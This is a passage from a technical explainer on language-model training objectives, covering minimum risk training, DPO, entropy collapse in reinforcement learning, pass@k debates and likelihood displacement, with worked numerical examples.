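The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.005, and 0.1 made translations much worse. Log-probabilities of whole sentences can easily differ by 40. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that difference gives the likelier candidate 55 times the weight of the other. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the likelier one gets only 1.2 times the weight, so less likely candidates still influence training.

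Minimum risk training, applied to a teacher-forced model, added between 5.2 and 7.2 BLEU on five Chinese-to-English test sets, but only about 1.5 for English to French and English to German. Shen and colleagues suggested that the Chinese-to-English gains were larger because the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence and because there is more room for improvement between more distant languages. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred the translation from minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and the one from teacher forcing in about 23%.

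The choice of metric mattered here too. A model trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference, scored 30.14 BLEU on the validation set, compared with 30.48 for teacher forcing and 36.71 for training on BLEU. The model trained on BLEU also had the best TER score, ahead of the model trained on TER itself.

### From minimum risk training to DPO

With two candidates, $y^+$ with reward 1 and $y^-$ with reward 0, the objective is just $Q(y^+)$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\pi(y^+ \mid x)^{\alpha}$ gives

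$$Q(y^+) = \frac{1}{1 + \big(\pi(y^- \mid x) / \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big)^{\alpha}} = \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

This is the logistic function of the scaled difference in log-probability. The DPO loss also applies $\sigma$ to such a difference, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, but it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the result. Like the DPO loss, the minimum risk objective can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more.

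The logarithm changes which pairs training concentrates on. Let $u$ be the number inside $\sigma$, which is negative when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The table shows how strongly training pushes on $u$.

| $u$ | Minimum risk, $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ | DPO, $\sigma(-u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The logarithm gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, which would otherwise have almost no effect on training. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes this weighting as important, because a version without it could make the model degenerate. However, a mislabeled pair that the model ranks correctly also gets nearly the full weight, so labeling errors can strongly affect training.

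The logarithm also changes what the model learns when judges disagree. If judges prefer response A to B 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(u) = 0.73$, which keeps some probability on B. The average reward under $Q$ keeps rising as $u$ grows, so minimum risk training would put all the probability on A. This advantage of DPO is smaller in practice, because most datasets record one label per pair, and a flexible model can keep fitting that label more closely by increasing $u$ indefinitely.

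The reference model removes differences in log-probability that existed before training. Suppose the chosen response is long and has a log-probability of −120, while the rejected one is short and has −60. Minimum risk training starts with a gap of −60, which may be due only to length, while DPO starts at $u = 0$.

*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss that connects minimum risk training to DPO. Like minimum risk training, it rescales over a set of candidates, but it uses probability ratios to a reference model and takes the logarithm. With two candidates, it becomes the DPO loss. The human-written answer always counts as the best candidate, so the method needs no preference labels. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions and had GPT-3.5 compare its answers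 with human ones. The win rate was 64% when the other candidates were the model's own responses, ranked by similarity to the human answer. It was 51% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same length and 27% for parallel scheduled sampling.

### How much of the gain came from the reward?

By 2019, minimum risk training was popular in translation research, but few people had asked why it worked. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox et al., 2019) proved that its objective does not maximize expected reward, because it rescales the model's probabilities over a set of candidates to form $Q$. Raising one candidate's probability under $Q$ always lowers another candidate's, whereas under the model itself, the probability can come from any output, including ones outside the set.

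Their counterexample has three outputs with rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. A single parameter $\theta$ sets their probabilities to $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$. Expected reward is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, but minimum risk training with two samples settles at about 0.295. The loss is small, with an expected reward of 0.560 instead of 0.5625. The proof shows that the method isn't guaranteed to maximize expected reward, but it gives no reason to expect large losses.

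The experiments raised a bigger doubt. For a single choice of token, the average REINFORCE update to the score from which the model computes token $i$'s probability is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the model's average reward. A right token with a probability of 0.001 therefore rises 200 times more slowly than one with a probability of 0.2. Choshen and colleagues simulated this with token distributions from a real translation model. Even with a noise-free reward, the right token reached first place within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose after a million steps, which they estimated to be about the length of real training. Minimum risk training showed the same pattern.

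Giving every token the same reward can still change the model. The average update is zero, but individual updates are not unless a baseline cancels the reward. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9. Nine times in ten, the model samples it and its score rises by 0.1 units. Otherwise, its score falls by 0.9 units. These changes balance in the long run, but training rarely repeats a prefix more than a few times, so the likely token usually becomes likelier. In the simulations, a single step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when one token has all the probability.

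Choshen and colleagues then trained a German-to-English Transformer using REINFORCE, with a reward based on BLEU. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. A constant reward of 1 raised BLEU almost as much, to 30.72. They suspected that much of the improvement came from a sharper distribution, which they called peakiness. Where the reward did help, it mostly moved the right token from second place to first, but in about half the cases where the model's first choice was wrong, the right token was in fourth place or lower.

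### The reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the model in the earlier experiment had little left to learn from the reward, because Choshen and colleagues had applied REINFORCE to text from the same collection the model had already trained on. Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the test on transcribed talks, with one model pretrained on those talks and another pretrained on other kinds of text. The BLEU scores are for greedy decoding.

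| Training | Pretrained on talks | Pretrained on other text | Rise in the top token's probability, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.49 | 19.74 | – |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 | 115% |
| REINFORCE | 33.84 | 22.34 | 89% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 34.20 | 24.31 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.52 | 26.98 | 104% |
| Teacher forcing on the talks | – | 28.25 | 25% |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method in the table but brought no improvement. At the usual learning rate it made the second model's translations worse, and at a lower rate it gained only about 0.1 BLEU. Sharpening therefore can't explain the 7.2-point gain from minimum risk training, which came close to teacher forcing even though the model was never shown the reference translations. Allowing negative weights, through a baseline or by rescaling the rewards, also raised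 scores by one to two points over plain REINFORCE.

Training could also raise correct tokens that the model had ranked low. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, moved more of these tokens out of the lowest ranks, as did using a baseline. But the extra exploration from the higher temperature lowered BLEU on the unfamiliar domain.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found small gains where the model had little left to learn, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer expected every method they tested to fail from random initialization. Shen and colleagues had said that training from random initialization was possible but much slower, though their candidate set always included the reference, unlike Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. The evidence that the reward has a real effect is convincing when the model is applied to new material. This fits Wang and Sennrich's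 finding that minimum risk training reduced hallucinations outside the training domain.

### Loss of entropy in large models

The closest modern counterpart to this work is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, samples a group of responses to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline.

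Entropy falls here too, and often much further. Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a summary of their work, reports that after 200 steps, a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The researchers fitted the relationship between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with

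$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

which implies a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy runs out. On its own, the curve doesn't prove that lost entropy limits performance, because entropy would fall and scores would level off in any training that converged.

Remedies for falling entropy are better evidence. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using them in that training library, explains that entropy falls when a likely token gets a better-than-average reward and rises when a rare one does. Restricting updates on the tokens that contribute most to the decline kept entropy more than ten times higher than in ordinary training. It also raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

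The formula $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$ helps explain why a baseline does not prevent the loss of diversity. Suppose a model writes one correct solution with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.01, and wrong ones otherwise. If we treat each solution as a single choice, the common correct solution gets a push 30 times as strong as the rare one, although both have the same reward. Expected reward doesn't depend on how many different correct solutions the model can still produce, so the objective includes no incentive to keep the rare one.

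RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model helps preserve diversity. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio, and a constant reward would leave the reference model unchanged. How much diversity survives depends on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely with $\beta = 1$, but about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. Some loss of entropy is therefore expected even when the objective is optimized exactly.

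Entropy can fall simply because a model has become rightly confident. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over long tasks, counts a sustained fall as collapse only when reward plateaus at the same time. The training program then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and continues with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the distribution spread out. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a harmful fall, in which a search agent's entropy declined from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

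Simpler remedies have worked less well. *STARE* (2026) finds that a higher sampling temperature delays the collapse without preventing it, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy bonus is not enough either. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that entropy bonuses and KL penalties can also make training unstable or limit the reward. Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the collapse. Candidates include how common algorithms clip large updates and the network's architecture.

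*PEAR* (2025) describes work from that year that deliberately sharpened models' output distributions by rewarding only low entropy, with no information about whether answers were right. This resembles the constant-reward experiment in translation, where the sharpening was a side effect.

### New answers or likelier ones?

Choshen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already near the top. It may similarly promote whole solutions that the starting model can already produce. Researchers test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the starting model should catch up with the trained model as $k$ grows.

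In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their starting models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both had many attempts at each problem. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read a starting model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

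An example shows how both results can hold. Before training, a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 16% to 47.5%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved each one within 64 sampled attempts, and 24% of its individual attempts succeeded. These problems were fairly easy for it, so they provide little evidence about problems it almost never solves. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting,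 though longer training also improved the reasoning modestly.

Some evidence from tasks with several steps points the other way. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the starting model had missed in all 64 attempts, and no longer solved one that the starting model had. They call this a substantial expansion, but it is hard to distinguish from chance. On 100 mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three.

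Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The fine-tuned model learned from expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, yet it gained three of the two-step questions and lost seven. The reinforcement-learning model could solve nine of those questions that the fine-tuned model could not, and the reverse was true for one.

These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what much longer training of larger models can add. They also used checkable answers instead of preferences. Even so, Yue and colleagues identified training on a stronger model's outputs as one reliable way to add solutions that a model lacks.

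### Why strong pretrained models made the old method workable

The solutions a starting model can already produce limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, but they also make it possible. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) states that training can reinforce a correct line of reasoning only if the model can sample it. Ranzato and colleagues' untrained network almost never produced anything worth reinforcing. A modern pretrained model solves many problems some of the time, which is the favorable case that Choshen and colleagues described as "nearly" correct.

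In GRPO, a group of responses provides no training signal if they all get the same reward, because each reward then equals the baseline. With eight responses per group, this happens in 92% of groups when the model's success rate is 1%, because all eight fail. It happens in fewer than 1% of groups at a success rate of 50%, and in 66% at a success rate of 95%, mostly because all eight succeed. The success rate has to be above about 8% for at least half the groups to contain a correct response.

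Modern tasks also offer more ways to succeed. Translation researchers scored each output against one reference, and Choshen and colleagues' analysis assumed a single right token at each step. Any solution that reaches the answer to a mathematics problem is acceptable, and so are many wordings of a chat response. A sample is therefore more likely to earn a reward, even though the responses are far longer than a headline.

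Too much teacher forcing before reinforcement learning can undo the advantage. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared models after different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Entropy collapsed in all of them during GRPO, but more severely after longer fine-tuning. The paper describes a cycle in which low entropy makes the responses in a group alike, so their rewards stop differing and the gradient disappears. The models could still solve nearly as many problems given enough attempts, but their chance of sampling a correct solution had fallen.

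When every attempt at a problem fails, the model still needs some outside help, as it did in MIXER. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at the edge of the model's ability and provides a small amount of teacher guidance on them. Once some attempts succeed and others fail, training switches to reinforcement learning. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

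Empty groups are less of a problem for preference training, because a judge can usually pick the better of two responses even when both are poor. But the responses still have to differ. As a policy loses entropy, its two responses to a prompt become more alike, and the judge's choice between them depends more on chance than on quality.

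## Do offline preference methods suffer a mismatch of the same kind?

Offline DPO has the mismatch that defines exposure bias, because every prefix it trains on comes from stored text. But some of DPO's best-documented failures also occur when responses are a single token long, or when the model wrote both responses itself, so exposure bias cannot be their main cause.

### One offline DPO update

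Suppose a dataset pairs the chosen response "She poured the tea into a cup" with the rejected response "She poured the cup into a cup", and the policy has the word probabilities given earlier. One update with $\beta = 0.1$ goes as follows:

1. The policy processes the stored chosen sentence and gives each word a probability based on the stored words before it. The log-probabilities add up to −1.78.
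2. It does the same for the stored rejected sentence, which gets −3.54.
3. The reference model processes both sentences in the same way. In the first update it is identical to the policy, so it gives the same two numbers.
4. The training program subtracts the reference model's gap between the sentences from the policy's gap. The result, $\Delta$, is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$.
5. The program changes the policy's parameters to reduce the loss.

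All four log-probabilities come from teacher forcing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the gradient used in the last step:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -c\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The update therefore combines a teacher-forcing step on the chosen sentence with an equally weighted step in the opposite direction on the rejected one. As with REINFORCE on the same two sentences, the terms for the shared opening cancel, and the update makes "tea" more likely and "cup" less likely.

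If the policy would rather write "She served the tea", this update never tests how it would go on.

### Three different mismatches

The prefix mismatch is exposure bias in the original sense. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) states it formally for a student model that learns from a teacher model's text. Offline DPO has the same mismatch, but no teacher distribution to measure the error against.

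The authorship mismatch arises when other models wrote the pairs, because the labels may then reflect which model wrote a response instead of how good it is. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) analyzes datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and a weaker one writes every rejected response. Any feature that is more common in one model's responses then helps predict the label. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the weaker one in 10%. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither use them, picks the chosen response 90% of the time without judging its quality.

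DPO can greatly amplify such habits. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets its reference probability multiplied by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, before rescaling. Real training normally stops well short of this minimum.

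The ranking mismatch exists because the loss compares finished responses, while the model generates them one token at a time. In the translation example, the policy already ranks the chosen sentence well above the rejected one, but greedy decoding makes a search error and produces the rejected one.

| Mismatch | Training | Use | Does it disappear if the current policy writes both responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
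| Prefix | Prefixes come from stored text | Prefixes come from the policy | Yes, while the responses are fresh |
| Authorship | Labels may track differences between authors | Users want better responses | Yes |
| Ranking | The loss compares two finished responses | The policy chooses among all possible tokens at each step | No |

### Two policies with the same loss

A loss that only ranks pairs can have the same value for a good policy and a terrible one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset's only label marks A as preferred to B.

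| | A | B | C | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | KL divergence from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cautious policy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Runaway policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.79 |

Both trained policies make A nine times as likely as B, but the runaway policy gives 90% of its probability to a response nobody rated. The DPO loss for this pair depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so it can't distinguish the two policies. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, depends on the policy in the same way, so it can't distinguish them either.

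The KL divergence in the last column does separate them. Under the runaway policy's own samples, it is

$$0.09 \log \tfrac{0.09}{0.45} + 0.01 \log \tfrac{0.01}{0.45} + 0.90 \log \tfrac{0.90}{0.10} \approx -0.14 - 0.04 + 1.98 \approx 1.79$$

Response C accounts for all of the positive part. RLHF estimates this penalty from responses the policy samples, so nine in ten of them would be C, and each would add a penalty of $\beta \log 9$. The dataset contains only A and B. Both have become less likely, but their log-probabilities don't show which responses gained the probability they lost.

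The runaway policy might be right, because the label gives no information about C's reward. It is the exact solution of the RLHF objective if C's reward is higher than A's by $\beta \log 45$, or about $3.8\beta$, while the cautious policy is the exact solution if C's reward lies at a particular point between A's and B's. A separate reward model's estimate for C would also be a guess, but once the policy starts producing C, developers can ask people to rate it.

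Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, compare RLHF and DPO using $\pi^*$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective. RLHF minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, with samples from the policy, while DPO corresponds to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, with samples from $\pi^*$. When the policy can't match $\pi^*$ exactly, RLHF tends to concentrate on the most likely responses under $\pi^*$, while DPO tends to spread probability over all of them and over poor responses that lie in between.

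This correspondence does not hold if the pairs leave out some responses. If $\pi^*$ is the cautious policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ is 0 for the cautious policy and 1.76 for the runaway one, even though both have the same DPO loss on the labeled pair.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The runaway policy reduces the loss while the probability of the chosen response falls from 0.45 to 0.09. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The minimum risk training objective also permits it.

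They produced it in about the simplest setting possible, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, at the point of the largest fall.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
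|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, as in the first row, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. A one-token response contains no prefix written by the model, so exposure bias cannot explain any of these results.

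Their explanation is geometric. A language model summarizes the prompt and prefix as a vector, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden state with that token's vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If those two vectors are similar, what they have in common cancels, and moving in the remaining direction can raise the score of a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

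For example, suppose "No", "Never" and "Yes" lie at −1, −2 and 1 along one direction and start with the probabilities of A, B and C. Moving the hidden state 2.2 units in the positive direction makes "No" nine times as likely as "Never", as the label requires, but it also raises "Yes" to 94% and cuts "No" to 5%. If training could instead adjust each word's score separately, it could reach the same ratio by raising "No" and lowering "Never" by equal amounts, which would put "No" at 84% and "Yes" at 6%. In this example, displacement happens because the words share a hidden state. In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, and Razin and colleagues' analysis includes that effect.

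This also limits how literally we can take a theorem by Pan and colleagues, which states that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. "Yes" never appeared in the pair, yet it gained most of the probability. The theorem is better read as meaning that the data provide no direct training signal for absent responses. Their probabilities can still change, because all probabilities must add up to one and responses share parameters.

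### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token. With $H^+$ for the sum over the chosen response and $H^-$ for the sum over the rejected one, their similarity score, called CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by CHES score and trained on 512 pairs from each of five levels. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more at higher scores and rose at the lowest level. The number of edits separating two responses, which earlier researchers had suggested as a cause, did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response also tended to be longer than the chosen one, so CHES partly measures length.

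The same effect can undo safety training. The researchers sampled two responses from a model to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better, and ran DPO. When both responses were refusals, as they were for over 70% of the prompts, a reward model picked the better one. Although the data always favored refusing over complying, refusals on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Many of the pairs ranked one refusal above a similar one, like "No" over "Never", and training shifted probability from refusals to compliance. The models had written these responses themselves, so training on text from another source did not cause the drop.

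Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise finds that an SFT term largely suppresses the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses.

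Without a remedy, a chosen response that becomes less likely early in training tends to keep falling in probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses over four passes through the data. Of those that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, reduced that share to 4.21% by pulling a response back toward its reference probability more strongly as it falls.

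### Does suppressing the rejected response cause the fall?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain displacement by an imbalance in DPO's gradients. For one pair,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y^-)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y^+)} = -\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.001, the loss is 200 times as sensitive to the rejected probability. Yan and colleagues argue that training therefore ends up suppressing the rejected response, and that the chosen response also becomes less likely because the two share tokens and patterns. In their toy model, with 4 prompts and 10 responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to responses that were not in the data.

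The imbalance arises partly from taking gradients with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal and opposite, as the update formula showed. Yan and colleagues themselves also find gradients of similar size at the level of single tokens. Shared hidden states are therefore a more convincing cause than the imbalance.

Their experiment with a real model, Baichuan2-33B, varied the source of each response in the pairs. A smaller model, Qwen, supplied the off-policy rejected responses. The last column shows the share of competition mathematics solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

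| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Change in chosen log-probability per token | Change in rejected log-probability per token | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | – | – | 25.7% |
| Policy | Policy | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% |
| Dataset solutions | Policy | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% |
| Policy | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% |

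Chosen responses became less likely only when the policy had generated both responses in the pair, which was also the most successful setup. A small drop is expected in that setup because, when the starting model generates the responses, their average change in log-probability is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is never positive. Any change to the policy must therefore lower the average log-probability over chosen and rejected responses together, at least on fresh samples.

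A fall in the chosen response's log-probability therefore doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to check where the probability went. Yan and colleagues expect it to scatter at random over unseen responses, whereas *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that it concentrates on outputs in which the model is already confident. Displacement is also riskier for mathematics problems because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, few responses to them are correct.

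### Early tokens

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) connect the ranking mismatch directly to exposure bias. A model is most uncertain at the start of a response, and a bad early choice can spoil the rest. But the DPO loss sums all token log-probabilities with equal weight, so hundreds of later tokens can outweigh the few early ones that shape the response.

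To see at what point chosen and rejected responses diverge in quality, one study cut 1,000 pairs of them at various lengths, had models complete the beginnings, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of beginnings from chosen responses scored higher than those from rejected responses, even when the beginnings were short. The gap grew as the beginnings got longer, then leveled off.

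Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and does not change the loss. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with POET |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 12.9% | 24.7% |
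| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 78.4% | 79.7% |

POET improved some results but lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, from 36.3% to 29.1%. It also assumes that the better response is already better at the point of truncation. This assumption can fail when the label depends on the final answer.

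Other results in the same paper suggest that equal length matters more than early tokens. On Mistral-7B, giving early tokens more weight raised the win rate from 12.9% to only 15.1%, and keeping the first half of each response raised it to 17.2%. A method that scores a random subset of tokens, designed to remove the effect of length, reached 22.4%. It does not favor early tokens, yet it achieved about four-fifths of POET's gain. Much of POET's benefit therefore probably comes from removing a length bias.

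The case for focusing on early tokens is stronger in safety training, where the first few words often determine whether a response is a refusal. POET raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B.

### Updates that stop too soon

The reference model can also weaken the training signal. Let $\Delta_\pi$ be the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same gap under the reference model. DPO scales each update by $\beta\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$.

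Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give an example with $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\pi = -1$. The policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, but it has improved on the reference model by 2, so the update's strength is only 0.12. If the strength depended on the policy's gap alone, it would be 0.73. They call this early weakening of the update premature satisfaction. It can affect many pairs, because even a reference model that had already been through preference training favored the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

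The proposed remedy, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$. It ignores the reference model when that model gives the rejected response the higher probability, and otherwise works like DPO. In a run with all other settings equal, the share of evaluation pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. An AI judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

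The headline gains are larger. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 34.7% for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and from 40.9% to 49.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the version behind these gains also used a stronger reference model and required a wider gap between the responses. The full method gained 8.9 points over DPO, averaged over both models and over raw and length-controlled win rates. The change to $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ alone accounted for 4.7 of those points.

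DPO's early stop isn't always a mistake. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the gap between the responses is

$$\Delta_{\pi^*} = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the chosen response is much longer, so that $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -60$, and its reward is 2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal gap is −40. The better response should remain less likely than the worse one, because any particular long text is improbable. HyPO would keep increasing the gap well beyond −40, so its gains come from optimizing a somewhat different objective. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify label errors whose effect the reference model would have limited.

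Improvements from new losses generally call for some caution. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and none was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. The best variant scored 53.9% to DPO's 49.8%, and even that difference was not significant, so the study could have missed real gains of a few points.

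### How much of this is exposure bias?

Premature satisfaction concerns the strength of an update on two stored responses and would occur even if the policy had written both, so it is not exposure bias. Early mistakes are closer to exposure bias, since they lead the policy to prefixes that may be missing from the pairs. But the gains from POET don't show how much harm those prefixes do.

Pan and colleagues identify exposure bias more clearly by analyzing a half-online version of DPO, in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the policy keeps generating new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, every pair gets nearly the same weight. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples with equal weight has no effect on average, for the same reason that a constant reward has none in REINFORCE. Training is then approximately SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from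 the reference model.

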